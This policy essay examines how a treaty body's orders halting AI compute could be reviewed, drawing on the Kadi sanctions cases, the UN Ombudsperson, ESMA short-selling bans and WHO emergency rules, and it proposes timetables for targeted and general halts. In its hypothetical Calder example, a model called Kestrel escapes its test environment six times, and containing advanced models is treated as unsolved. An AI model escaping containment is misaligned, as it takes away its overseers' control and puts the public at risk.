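By then Kadi gained little from winning. The UN had already taken him off its list in October 2012, after a review by an Ombudsperson whose office did not exist when he first sued. The dispute had lasted almost 12 years. No developer could wait that long, but the courts worked out some rules that a halt treaty could use from the first day.

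### Surprise is needed only once

The EU courts accept that a first freeze has to come as a surprise, because someone who knew about it beforehand could empty the account. Under the 2008 judgment, the authorities may list a person without a prior hearing, but they must give the reasons when they do so or as soon as possible afterwards.

A later case set a stricter rule for keeping someone on the list. In June 2008, after losing in its own courts, the British government lifted its ban on the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition group. The British ban had been the basis for the group's EU listing. Three weeks later, EU governments kept the group on the list, relying on a French criminal investigation, and told it about the new grounds only after they had decided. The General Court annulled the decision that December, one day after the hearing.

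France appealed, and in *France v People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran* (2011), the Court of Justice held that the EU should have disclosed the new evidence and heard the group before renewing the freeze. The group's money was already frozen, so advance notice could not have helped the group move it.

The same reasoning would apply to a halt. Once a developer's chips are off, the body can show the developer any new grounds before deciding to keep the chips off. The main exception would be an order that extended the halt to a second data centre, because that would be the first order for that site.

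### How the court tests secret evidence

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2013), the last ruling in Kadi's case, sets out how judges should handle evidence that a government wants to keep secret:

1. The authority has to prove its reasons. The listed person does not have to prove innocence.
2. The judges may ask for the evidence, and the authority cannot refuse to show it to them merely because it is secret.
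3. The judges decide whether security really prevents disclosure to the listed person. If it does not, and the authority still refuses to disclose the material, they ignore it.
4. If security does prevent disclosure, the judges look for a compromise, such as a summary. They also consider whether the secret evidence deserves less weight because the person could not answer it.
5. They then check whether each reason is specific enough and has evidence behind it. One good reason can be enough to uphold the listing.

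One allegation against Kadi was that firms he owned in Albania had passed money to extremists. The Court found this too vague, because the summary did not identify the firms, the extremists or the dates. The other allegations were specific enough for Kadi to answer. He did so, and the Commission could not support any of them with evidence.

Reports differed on why it had none. Courthouse News wrote that EU authorities had refused to present evidence because of national security concerns. According to European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013), the Commission had nothing to present except the UN's summary. The second explanation is more worrying for a halt body, because a national regulator could be in the same position. The regulator might cut the power to a data centre based on a two-page order from the halt body, then have to defend the order in court without having seen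 the test results. The treaty could avoid this by requiring the halt body to send its file to any court that reviews the regulator's action.

Governments may not cooperate with a review. FDD (2013), an American think-tank, carried a report that EU governments feared having to publish confidential intelligence. The Court's procedure partly addresses this fear, since judges can read the file in private. But the intelligence often belongs to a country outside the EU, which may not trust foreign judges with it.

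### The Ombudsperson

The Security Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson in 2009 and strengthened it in 2011. A person on the ISIL and Al-Qaida list can apply to it without first persuading a government to help.

| Stage | What happens | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The listed person asks to come off the list and explains why | No deadline |
| Information gathering | The Ombudsperson asks the relevant governments for facts and evidence | Four months, with up to two more |
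| Dialogue | The Ombudsperson questions the person, often face to face, and writes a report | Two months, with up to two more |
| Recommendation | The committee reads the report and discusses it with the Ombudsperson | About one month |
| Decision | If the recommendation is to delist, the listing ends automatically unless the committee or Council intervenes | Up to 60 days |

The Ombudsperson asks whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for the listing today. Someone who has cut ties with a terrorist group can therefore come off the list even if the original decision was right, so delisting does not necessarily clear a person's name.

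The voting rule gives the recommendation most of its force. If the Ombudsperson recommends delisting, the committee can keep the person on the list only if all 15 members agree. If they don't, any member can refer the case to the full Security Council, which needs nine votes and no veto to adopt a decision. The freeze stays in force until the Council decides, so a deadlock there might leave the person listed.

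Ombudsperson Richard Malanjum reported 111 accepted requests in *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson* (Malanjum, 2024), the latest full count found here. The committee had decided 102 of them through the full process, granting 71 and refusing 31. As a result, 66 individuals and 28 organisations had come off the list.

The success rate has fallen from 77% to 50%. By August 2018, the Office of the Ombudsperson (2018) had counted 57 requests granted and 17 refused. From then until September 2024, the committee granted 14 and refused 14. The people with the strongest cases may have applied first, and 28 decisions are too few to show that the process has become harsher.

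Successive Ombudspersons have complained that they lack institutional independence. The UN has engaged them on consultancy contracts, which give weaker protection than a judge's fixed term. The Security Council must also keep renewing the office's mandate, which currently runs until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*. Ombudspersons also depend on governments for access to evidence. Ombudsperson Malanjum had 22 standing arrangements for classified information, but seven states did not reply to him in the two cases that finished during his six-month reporting period.

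The office also covers only one sanctions list. People on the other UN lists have to apply through a contact point called the Focal Point for Delisting. The Council strengthened the Focal Point in 2024 (United Nations, *Security Council Bolsters Mandate of Focal Point for Delisting*, 2024) but did not give those people access to the Ombudsperson. Malanjum received no new requests in those six months and suggested that low awareness of the office could be one reason so few people apply.

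A halt body could copy the voting rule more easily than the timetable, since nine months is far too long to keep a healthy company's chips off. The rule would still need some changes. If all 15 members of the Executive Council in the If Anyone Builds It draft had to agree to override a reviewer, any member could free its own national developer by voting against the override once the reviewer had sided with the developer. A two-thirds vote that excluded the developer's home state would make this harder.

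### Why a halt might escape review

National courts usually cannot hear cases against international organisations, because treaties and national laws give such organisations immunity. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, victims sued the UN in New York. A federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that the UN was immune, even though the victims said it had never set up the claims procedure it had promised.

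Immunity prevents a hostile government from using its own courts to paralyse an organisation, and a halt body would need that protection more than most. The case for immunity is stronger if injured people can bring their claims elsewhere. In *Waite and Kennedy v Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights treated a reasonable alternative as an important factor in deciding whether a national court could respect an organisation's immunity. Setting up its own independent reviewer would therefore also help protect a halt body from national courts.

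International courts would not provide the missing review without a new treaty provision. Only states can be parties to contentious cases at the International Court of Justice, so a developer could not sue there and nobody could sue the halt body there. The EU courts review the acts of EU institutions, so Kadi had to challenge the EU regulation that carried out his UN listing.

The state that carries out a halt might also deny responsibility. In *Behrami and Saramati* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights rejected complaints about international forces in Kosovo because it attributed their conduct to the UN, which it had no power to judge. But in *Nada v Switzerland* (2012), it held Switzerland responsible for enforcing a UN travel ban against a man who lived in a tiny Italian enclave surrounded by Swiss territory and so could hardly leave home. The court thought Switzerland had some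 freedom to soften the ban. A halt order that specified the exact data halls and hour would leave a national regulator much less freedom, so the regulator could more plausibly blame the halt body.

*Kadi* provides a way round this, because the Court reviewed the EU's measure even though the EU had little choice about adopting it. But that approach requires a local measure to review. If hardware stopped because three international bodies had withheld a signature, no national regulator would have acted, so there would be no such measure. A judge could declare the halt unlawful but could not produce the missing signature.

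### What the draft treaties offer

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the coalition version of MIRI's draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its dispute procedure is almost the same as the one in the If Anyone Builds It draft. A state with a concern about another state notifies it, and that state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that fails, the complaining state can ask the Executive Council to help adjudicate. The Council can hold closed technical sessions. If it finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.

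This procedure would help one government challenge another, but it is poorly suited to challenging a halt. It covers concerns about "the implementation of this Agreement", which could include a halt order, but in every step the respondent is a state, so the agency never has to answer a complaint about its own order. The Council would also be a doubtful judge, because it supervises the agency and might have approved the halt. The drafters borrowed much of the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also lets states take disputes to the International Court of Justice, but they left that option out of their own dispute article.

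Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, a state can appeal to the Director-General or the Council against a delay. The draft provides no similar appeal against a refusal or a pause, which would usually do more harm than a delay.

Under the coalition version, an American developer might get a pause lifted by persuading the US government to use its veto, while a Brazilian developer would have to persuade a foreign government. The United States and China would also review each other's use of force. If the Council needed consensus to find that one of them had attacked a data centre unnecessarily, the attacker could block the finding.

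In both drafts only states can start these procedures. A developer would need a government to bring its case, much as Kadi in 2001 needed one to take his to the sanctions committee. The developer's own government might refuse, perhaps because it had voted for the halt or wanted a favour from another member. A hospital in a country that had never joined the treaty would have no government entitled to complain.

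States have accepted better access to review under the law of the sea. Companies that mine the international seabed need a contract with the International Seabed Authority, and they can bring certain disputes with the Authority before a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The comparison is imperfect because a halted developer, unlike a mining company, may have no contract with the body it wants to sue. But states could give developers and users the same kind of access in the treaty itself.

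### Four possible reviewers

The table compares reviewers as states might realistically design them, which in some cases is better than how existing ones work.

| Reviewer | Speed | Independence | Access to secrets | Power to lift a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National court | Days for an urgent ruling, often years for a final one | Strong in some countries, weak in others | Only what the halt body or a government supplies | Over its own regulator's acts |
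| Standing tribunal | Hours or days, if judges are on call | Strong, with fixed terms and a separate budget | Full, if the treaty requires it | Full |
| Ombudsperson | Days, with enough staff | Moderate, depending on contract and budget | By agreement with each government | A recommendation, strong or weak depending on the voting rule |
| Political council | Hours if its members agree, otherwise no limit | Weak | Members' own intelligence | Full |

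National courts already exist and can be brave, but they could contradict one another. If an American judge lifted a halt and a French judge upheld it, a dangerous run might continue in America. A court might also favour a national company, or accept its government's word on security without much checking.

The sanctions committee shows the weakness of a political council. Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2026) says that by early August 2026, Council members had still not agreed on who would chair the Council's committees that year. In June, media outlets reported that the United States, Britain and France were holding up a request from China and Pakistan to list the Balochistan Liberation Army, citing too little evidence of links to ISIL or Al-Qaida. That may well have been their real reason, but outsiders have no independent finding to check it against.

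A council can also correct a listing when political circumstances change. In November 2025 the Security Council removed Syria's interim president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, from the list, as Security Council Report's *UN Documents for Counter-Terrorism* records. Few developers could expect that much diplomatic attention.

A standing tribunal looks best for reviewing a halt, mainly because it could see all the evidence and make one decision that applied everywhere. But halts might be so rare that its judges would have no cases for years, and they would need regular exercises to stay ready. States would also argue over who appointed them. Drawing a panel of three by lot from a longer list, and excluding nationals of the developer's home state, would make it harder for any government to choose the judges.

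An ombudsperson would still be useful for people who could not manage a lawsuit. A clinic that had lost its software could call the office, which could ask the operator what had happened and take the strongest cases to the tribunal. In the sanctions system, 64 of the 111 people or groups who applied had a lawyer, and the other 47 applied without one.

### How closely to check the science

Judges who know little about AI could easily make a halt decision worse. Suppose, for illustration, that a halt body's technical findings are right in 90 cases out of 100. If judges decided every case afresh and were right in 80, they would double the number of mistakes. If they intervened only where they found a clear fault, they might correct four of the body's ten mistakes and wrongly overturn one correct finding, leaving seven mistakes.

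Courts have tried both closer and looser review. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the US Supreme Court said judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. In *Kadi*, Advocate General Yves Bot wanted judges to look only for obvious errors in the reasons for a listing. The Court of Justice instead went through the reasons and the evidence one by one.

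The kind of question under review partly explains the difference. Whether Kadi's firms had paid extremists was a question about the past, and judges answer such questions every day. A halt depends on a prediction about what a model will do, but that prediction rests on facts that a reviewer can check closely without claiming to know more about AI than the evaluators.

In the specimen order against Calder, for example, the reviewer could check the logs to see whether Kestrel left its test environment six times. It could ask whether a faulty setting caused two of the escapes, and have independent evaluators run 20 new tests on isolated chips. It should then check whether the results meet the published criterion. The next step could sensibly follow *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), an EU merger case in which judges had to check that the evidence was accurate, reliable, consistent and complete,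 and that it could support the conclusion.

The reviewer should give the Council more freedom to decide whether the remaining risk justified the halt, because that is a political judgement about how much danger people should accept. The reviewer could still ask whether the Council had considered a narrower order. If Calder could show that disconnecting Hall B alone would have removed the danger, the Council should have to explain why it cut the power to two halls.

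A halt body that controlled the tests could choose a method that almost any model would fail, and a reviewer who deferred on method would miss it. Technical assessors who sit with the judges but do not work for the body or any developer could help catch this, but they would be as hard to find as independent members for the halt panel.

### Running the chips while the case continues

A developer will usually ask the reviewer to suspend the halt while it decides the case. Automatic suspension would be a mistake, because every developer would appeal immediately and the most dangerous run could finish before the reviewer ruled. EU courts suspend a measure only if the applicant has an arguable case, faces serious and irreparable harm, and has interests that outweigh those on the other side. They generally treat financial loss as reparable unless it threatens the company's survival.

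The invented figures from the earlier calculation, $20 billion of harm a day from a real danger and $2 billion a day from a mistaken halt, show how rarely suspension would make sense. The restart cost no longer matters, because the halt has already happened. If *p* is the chance that the danger is real, the reviewer should suspend the halt only if

*p* × 20 < (1 − *p*) × 2.

That requires *p* to be below about 9%. Before the halt, the body could skip a one-day hearing only if it saw at least a 52% chance of danger. A reviewer who thought the chance was 30% might conclude that the body should have heard the developer first, but still refuse to turn the chips back on.

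This seems unfair to the developer, but the alternative is to risk a disaster to correct a procedural mistake. A fast final ruling and a reviewer who can narrow the order in the meantime would serve the developer better. The judges might let other customers return, allow safety tests under inspection, or release enough hardware to run a hospital's software, while still keeping the suspicious run halted.

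Sanctions law has similar exceptions. The Security Council lets people on its sanctions lists use frozen money for basic expenses such as food, rent and legal fees. In December 2024 it indefinitely extended a humanitarian aid exemption from its ISIL and Al-Qaida sanctions. Similar exceptions in the treaty would make reviewing a halt much easier, because the reviewer could release a hospital from the halt without having to question the whole order.

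### Paying for a mistake

A halt can be mistaken in more than one way. The body might have ignored evidence that any careful official would have checked. It might have acted sensibly on six escapes out of 20 and learned a week later that the model was harmless. Or it might have been right about the danger but broken its own procedure.

EU law compensates people mainly for serious breaches of the law, and awards can be small even then. Safa Nicu Sepahan, an Iranian engineering company, won the annulment of its EU sanctions listing because the EU had no evidence for it. The company claimed several million euros in compensation. In 2014 the General Court awarded it €50,000 for damage to its reputation and nothing for lost business, because the company had not proved those losses. The Court of Justice upheld the result in 2017.

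A developer could prove its losses more easily, since it could show what it had been earning the day before. But those losses could be too large for an international body to pay. In the earlier example, a mistaken halt with a hearing after one day cost $22 billion, about six times the UN's regular budget for 2024. A body that had to pay that much for an honest mistake might hesitate to halt a dangerous model.

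One solution would be to compensate developers in full only when the body had been careless or dishonest, and up to a cap when a reasonable halt turned out to be unnecessary. Developers who had hidden logs or misled inspectors would get nothing. Hospitals and other essential services could recover their extra costs even after a justified halt, because they had not created the danger and could not have prevented it.

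Under the coalition version of MIRI's draft, the members of the Executive Council pay the regular budget. If compensation for mistaken halts came from that budget, the states with the most power over halts would help pay for it, which should make them more careful. They would also have a reason to deny mistakes, so the tribunal should decide on compensation.

The drafters suggest that the United States could use its constitutional power to take private property for public purposes, with payment, when it moves chips into monitored facilities. An American developer might try to extend this to a halt and sue its own government for the lost use of its hardware, but it could easily lose. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle the landowners to payment.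 A claim by a developer in another country would depend on that country's law, so two companies halted by the same order could receive very different amounts unless the treaty set a common rule.

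## Time limits, confirmation and renewal

A developer has to request review of a halt order and then wait for it, but an expiry date on the order protects the developer even if nobody challenges it. If the halt body stops a training run overnight on thin evidence, the order can lapse after a few days unless the body has by then disclosed its evidence, held a hearing and voted again. This keeps a hasty decision from becoming permanent by default, though the developer still loses those days.

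The more procedure comes before an order, the longer the order can reasonably last. An order that one official issued after a telephone call might last three days, and one that a council adopted after a full hearing might last three months. The decision to confirm an order has to add something that the original decision lacked. The specimen order against Calder doesn't meet this requirement, because the Council that issued it would also confirm it.

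### Fourteen days for a restraining order

An American federal judge can order someone to stop doing something before that person knows about the case. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs these temporary restraining orders. The applicant must swear to specific facts showing that irreparable harm would occur before the other side could be heard. The applicant's lawyer must also describe any attempt to give notice and explain why the judge should not require it. The judge must record the hour of the order and the reasons for acting without notice.

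The order lasts at most 14 days. The judge can extend it for a similar period if there is good cause, and for longer if the restrained party agrees. She must hear the application for a longer order, called a preliminary injunction, ahead of almost all her other work. If the applicant does not pursue that application, she must dissolve the first order. The restrained party can also ask her to lift the order on two days' notice, or on shorter notice if she allows it.

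The Supreme Court has enforced the time limit on restraining orders. In *Granny Goose Foods v. Brotherhood of Teamsters* (1974), a lower court had punished a union for striking more than six months after a judge issued a restraining order against it. The Supreme Court held that the order had expired long before the strike, so the union had not violated it. In *Sampson v. Murray*, decided the same year, a judge had extended a restraining order past the limit. The Court treated the extended order as a preliminary injunction, which the losing side could appeal.

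Of the models considered here, this one comes closest to accepting a deadline in place of an initial hearing, because the longer order requires a hearing and usually stronger proof. However, the judge is independent of the applicant from the start. A halt body that investigated a developer and also ordered the halt would be both applicant and judge, so someone else would need to decide whether the halt should continue.

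### Three months for a ban on short selling

A short seller sells borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. In a crisis, short selling can push prices down further, so EU law lets the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) restrict or ban it. ESMA can act only if national regulators have not dealt adequately with a cross-border threat to markets or financial stability, and its order overrides theirs.

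Under Article 28 of Regulation 236/2012, ESMA must consult the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the whole financial system, before imposing a measure. It must also send national regulators its proposal and evidence at least 24 hours before the measure takes effect, unless that is impossible. Traders get no such warning, and the measure binds them once ESMA publishes a notice online or at a later time stated in the notice. The notice must include the measure's duration, the reasons for it and the supporting evidence. The measure expires after three months unless ESMA renews it.

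The United Kingdom argued that this gave an EU agency too much discretion. The Court of Justice disagreed in 2014 because conditions and criteria limited the power, according to the press release *Judgment in Case C-270/12* (2014). The judgment counted the temporary nature of the measures among those limits. The barristers' chambers that represented Britain noted in *Short selling regulation upheld* (2014) that, to reach this result, the Court had to stress how narrow the power was. An academic paper, *The European Court of Justice selling us short?*, called the decision disappointing, partly because it was brief and did not fully engage with the Advocate General's arguments. The ruling supports a narrow emergency power with an expiry date, but gives little indication of how much the date alone limits discretion.

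To renew a measure, ESMA consults and notifies the same authorities as before, and the regulation does not limit the number of renewals. The deadline makes ESMA reconsider the measure and publish its reasons again, but it does not give traders the right to a hearing that they lacked at first.

In March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, ESMA used the power to require investors to report short positions once they reached 0.1% of a company's share capital, instead of 0.2%. It renewed the measure three times and let it expire in March 2021. The EU then made the lower threshold permanent through ordinary rule-making, from January 2022. This seems a fair way to make an emergency rule last, since the permanent version had to go through a slower process.

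An ESMA ban affects only trades made after it begins. A compute halt interrupts work already under way and can put a developer out of business, so three months without a hearing would be far too long.

### The polio emergency

The WHO's temporary recommendations advise governments on matters such as travel, trade and vaccination during a health emergency. Under Article 15 of the *International Health Regulations (2005)*, they expire after three months. The Director-General can extend them for up to three months at a time, but not beyond the second World Health Assembly after the emergency was declared. The Assembly, where all member states sit, normally meets every May, so this limit falls roughly one to two years after the declaration.

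The Director-General declared an emergency over polio on 5 May 2014, and the second Assembly after that met in May 2015. Before it met, WHO (2015) reported that the Emergency Committee would consider whether the temporary recommendations should continue past the Assembly or whether standing recommendations, which are meant for long-term use, were necessary. The Assembly's resolution, *Poliomyelitis* (2015), urged the affected states to follow the temporary recommendations fully and did not mention the time limit.

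The recommendations were still in force eleven years later. WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reports that the committee met on 14 May 2026. The Director-General extended the recommendations from that month, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status*. The Kabul Tribune's *WHO Extends Global Polio Emergency as Afghanistan and Pakistan Remain Endemic* reports that the extension was not announced until 25 August. By then, a three-month extension that began in May had ended or was about to end.

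If each committee meeting found a new emergency and restarted the time limit, as the WHO might argue, the outer limit would never apply to an emergency that continued. A simpler explanation is that nobody had much reason to enforce the limit. The recommendations do not bind states, no court can strike them down, and polio is still spreading. In an earlier statement on ReliefWeb, the committee acknowledged concern about how long the emergency had lasted and then recommended extending it for another three months.

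The WHO has also shown how to replace temporary measures properly. According to Nannini and Burci's *Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), the temporary recommendations for COVID-19 and mpox continued for three months after both emergencies ended in May 2023, and in August the Director-General issued standing recommendations for the first time. He had to consult a separate committee of experts first and then submit the recommendations to the Assembly. The Regulations set no time limit for standing recommendations, but he gave both sets an end date anyway. The COVID-19 change still came late, since the second Assembly after that emergency was declared had met in May 2021.

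A halt body could also turn temporary measures into standing ones, but it would need a stronger outer time limit. A developer whose chips had been shut off would have a strong incentive to enforce that limit, and the treaty should let it apply directly to the independent reviewer on the day the limit passed.

### When emergency powers last

In *International authority and the emergency problematique*, Kreuder-Sonnen (2019) studied how international organisations gain powers in a crisis and what happens to those powers later. He calls these sudden gains "authority leaps", as distinct from the slow growth of bureaucracies, and finds that they tend to become permanent.

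One of his cases is Resolution 1373, which the Security Council adopted without public debate less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It required every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze suspects' assets and tighten its borders. Many of these duties came from a treaty that only a minority of states had joined. The Council had previously dealt mostly with particular conflicts, but now it was making general law with no end date. It did so again in 2004, 2014 and 2017. Brazil, India, Pakistan and many other states objected in 2004 but won only a few changes to the wording. By 2014 hardly anyone outside universities objected.

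He found the same pattern in the WHO's powers after SARS and in the euro crisis. As a condition of its third bailout, Greece had to let its lenders review economic bills before they reached parliament and potentially veto them.

Kreuder-Sonnen's article gives several reasons for this tendency. The most powerful states usually hold the new powers and bear little of the burden, so they have little reason to give them up. Rules that require unanimity or a large majority make it hard for anyone else to take the powers away. International law also changes through practice, so an unchallenged precedent can support the next action. Courts are also reluctant to strike down measures during a crisis.

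Some organisations did accept limits on their emergency powers. Kreuder-Sonnen's *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, an E-International Relations article summarising his later book, contrasts Resolution 1373 with the Security Council's blacklists of suspected terrorists. The United States and most other permanent members wanted to keep both powers, but the Council accepted limits only on the blacklists. The WHO also accepted restrictions after criticism of its response to swine flu.

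He attributes the difference to how convincingly each side could argue about proportionality. Supporters of a power do well while people still fear the crisis and the measures appear to work, but opponents do well once the fear has faded and they can point to harm to widely recognised individual rights. The dispute over the blacklists was most intense between 2006 and 2012, when people were less afraid and Kadi and others could show that they had never had a hearing. Resolution 1373 mainly interfered with the rights of states, which attracted less sympathy.

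The book *Emergency powers of international organizations* bases a general theory on only six case studies. It is also hard to judge how convincing an argument was without looking at whether it won. Still, the theory suggests that a halt body's powers would be more likely to shrink if a halt shut down hospital software than if it mainly cost a few foreign companies money. It also suggests that if a halt prevents a disaster, people may stop fearing one, and the developers' case for restarting will sound stronger although the danger is the same.

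The body's powers can grow even if each order has a deadline. Every halt could expire on time while the Council gradually accepted weaker evidence for new ones. One safeguard would be to require member states to vote every few years on whether the body should keep its emergency power.

### A halt that lasts one or two years

Buterin wanted the world to be able to cut its compute for one or two years, which fits poorly with these short deadlines. With three-month terms, a two-year halt would need seven renewals. If each vote had a 95% chance of passing, independently of the others, the halt would have about a 70% chance of lasting the full two years. If every term after the first lasted six months, it would need only four renewals, and the chance would rise to about 81%. In practice the votes would not be independent, because a council that had renewed a halt six times would probably renew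 it again.

Frequent votes also affect what developers do. A company that expects the halt to end in March may keep its staff, buy more chips and prepare a very large training run for April. The restart could then be more dangerous than if there had been no halt. A company that expects a two-year halt is more likely to move its engineers to other work. But a two-year order made overnight in an emergency would be indefensible, because developers and users would have had almost no say in it.

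The body could solve this problem by following the WHO's move from temporary to standing measures. It could use its emergency power for the first three months while states and the public considered a proper rule for a longer halt. Everyone affected would have had a chance to comment before the body adopted the rule, so the rule could safely last for six months or a year at a time.

A vote to renew a general halt would also have to consider different evidence. In a targeted halt, evaluators can retest the model, and the results may change the Council's mind. During a general halt, developers train few new models, so the Council might debate the same forecast every time. It would do better to ask what people had achieved with the extra time. Before each renewal, the body could publish what researchers and governments had planned to do, how much they had finished, and what they could do with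 six more months. Very little progress would be a good argument for ending the halt.

### When the vote fails

The treaty must also say whether halted work restarts or the halt continues when a deadline passes without a valid decision. Restarting favours developers and the states that host them, because they only have to prevent a decision. Continuing the halt favours anyone who wants the hardware off, including rival companies the order does not cover.

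Suppose nine of the Council's 15 members want to continue a halt, six want to end it, and any decision needs ten votes. Neither side has enough votes, so the outcome depends on the default. If the halt ends by default, the chips come back on although most members think they are dangerous. If it continues by default, the chips stay off, and they would stay off even if seven members were on each side and one was undecided.

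With a simple majority, the nine would win under either default, but the six could still try to prevent a vote by staying away. Only nine members would then remain, one short of the quorum in the If Anyone Builds It draft, and the default would decide the matter. If the default were continued halt, staying away would not help the same six, but any six members who wanted the chips to stay off could block a vote this way.

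The Security Council has used both kinds of default. It imposed sanctions on Iraq in August 1990 with no end date. Lifting them required a new resolution that any permanent member could veto, and most of the sanctions stayed in force until May 2003. For Iran, the Council reversed the default after the 2015 nuclear deal. If a party to the deal complained, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered this process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September after the vote failed. Russia and China denied that the return was valid.

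The If Anyone Builds It draft also contains both defaults. An emergency change to a training limit lapses without the Council's approval, but a pause on a training run does not, so an official who expected to lose a Council vote would have good reason to prefer a pause. Buterin's proposal builds continued halt into the hardware, which stays off unless it receives new signatures each week.

For a targeted halt, restart is the better default, because the body chose to act before holding a hearing and should have to keep justifying the order. But a full restart could be reckless, because Calder's run had only about 28 hours left when it stopped, and one missed meeting could let it finish. It would be safer to let the training resume under inspection but keep the model on site and disconnected from outside networks for another week. If the Council had failed to meet, it could vote during that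 week.

A general halt should also end if nobody confirms it, since otherwise a few states could keep most of the world's AI hardware off indefinitely. But if every developer restarted at once, they could end up in a race, so the hardware could return in stages over a month, starting with hardware for the finished models that hospitals and other users need and ending with hardware for the largest training runs. A state that blocked the confirmation vote would gain little in the first fortnight, and the others would have time to try again.

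### A timetable for one training run

The timetable below applies to a targeted halt like the one against Calder. The Director-General issues the order so that the Council, a separate and wider body, can confirm it.

| Time | Who decides | Who learns what | Who can speak | If nobody decides | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | Director-General | Developer, operator and host regulator get the order, its main ground and its expiry time | Developer, by telephone, if a warning is safe | The run continues | US restraining order without notice |
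| 24 hours | Director-General can narrow or withdraw the order | Developer gets full reasons, test results and a usable gist of any secret evidence. The public gets the order | Developer, operator and users, first in writing and then at a hearing at about hour 30 | The halt continues to hour 72 | ESMA's duty to publish reasons, with a deadline as a design choice |
| 72 hours | Council can confirm until day 14 | Everyone gets the vote totals and the grounds | The Council reads the record of the hearing | Training resumes under inspection, and the model stays on site | Design choice. A US party can seek to lift a restraining order on two days' notice |
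| Day 14 | Tribunal can allow the halt until day 30 | Developer gets all evidence that the body can safely disclose | Developer, operator, host state, victims and users | As at 72 hours | The 14-day limit in Rule 65 |
| Day 30 | Council can renew until day 90 | Developer gets new test results and measurable conditions for restarting | Developer and operator | As at 72 hours | US mining orders, which expire after 30 days without a public hearing |
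| Day 90 | Council can renew for up to three months, and the tribunal checks the decision | Developer gets any new evidence before the vote | Everyone who could speak on day 14 | The halt ends | ESMA's and the WHO's three-month limits |

The 24-hour deadline has a partial precedent in Article 27 of the same EU regulation. *Powers of intervention of competent authorities and of ESMA* describes the rule that a national regulator acting against ESMA's opinion must publish a full explanation within 24 hours of receiving the opinion. The duty to disclose new evidence before a renewal follows the EU courts' rule for sanctions.

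The deadlines would create some bad incentives. A developer might withhold its logs for three days and hope that the Council could not confirm the halt without them. The tribunal could pause the deadline for as long as the developer refused to hand over specific material, but the body should not be able to pause it on its own. The body might also evade the deadlines by letting an order expire and issuing a new one an hour later, so it should need new evidence for a second order against the same run.

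### A timetable for a general halt

| Time | Who decides | Who learns what | Who can speak | If nobody decides | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | Council by video, or the Director-General if it can't meet in time | All host regulators, developers and essential services get the start time and the exemptions | Nobody, so earlier consultation has to stand in for a hearing | All hardware keeps running | Design choice |
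| 24 hours | Duty officers decide urgent requests for exemptions | The public gets full reasons and the vote totals | Grid operators, health ministries and user associations | Exemptions agreed in advance apply | ESMA's power to make exceptions |
| 72 hours | Council can confirm until day 30 | States get the evaluators' report | One speaker for each group, and the developer whose model caused the alarm | Hardware restarts in stages | Design choice |
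| Day 14 | Tribunal checks the evidence and the exemptions | Everyone gets its ruling | The same groups, and anyone else in writing | The halt continues to day 30 | Design choice |
| Day 30 | All member states vote on an extension to day 90 | The public gets a draft rule for a longer halt | Anyone, during 45 days of public comment | Hardware restarts in stages | The draft treaty's 30-day limit on emergency thresholds |
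| Day 90 | All member states vote on the rule, for up to six months at a time | The public gets answers to the main objections | Nobody new, since comments closed on day 75 | Hardware restarts in stages | The WHO's move to standing recommendations |

More of these steps are design choices, because none of the three models stops an entire industry's existing work. The two schedules differ from the first hour, because the body can keep a targeted order secret among a few people, but a general order has to reach regulators in dozens of countries. If one regulator acted within an hour and another took ten, developers in the slower country would gain nine hours. A single start time would reduce this advantage but give every developer some warning.

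Hearing every party individually within 72 hours would be impractical. If 20 developers, 40 operators and 60 states each spoke for half an hour, the hearings would take 60 hours without a break. The body could give the developer behind the alarm its own hearing and let the others share speakers, but a speaker shared with competitors might leave out a careful developer's best argument. That developer should be able to send the argument to the tribunal in writing before day 14.

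The conditions for restarting are harder to write, too. Calder can restart by producing logs and passing 60 tests, but no single developer can meet a condition that depends on the whole industry, such as a reliable way to keep advanced models inside their test environments. Researchers might find one in six months or never. The body could still let individual developers resume work it had found safe, if the hardware allowed exemptions.

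An outer limit of two years would be sensible for a halt that might otherwise have no natural end. States that wanted to continue the halt after that should have to amend the treaty and put the amendment to their parliaments. Two years is an arbitrary figure, and the limit might end a halt while the danger remained. But if governments could not persuade their parliaments after two years of debate, it would be hard to justify continuing the halt under an emergency power.
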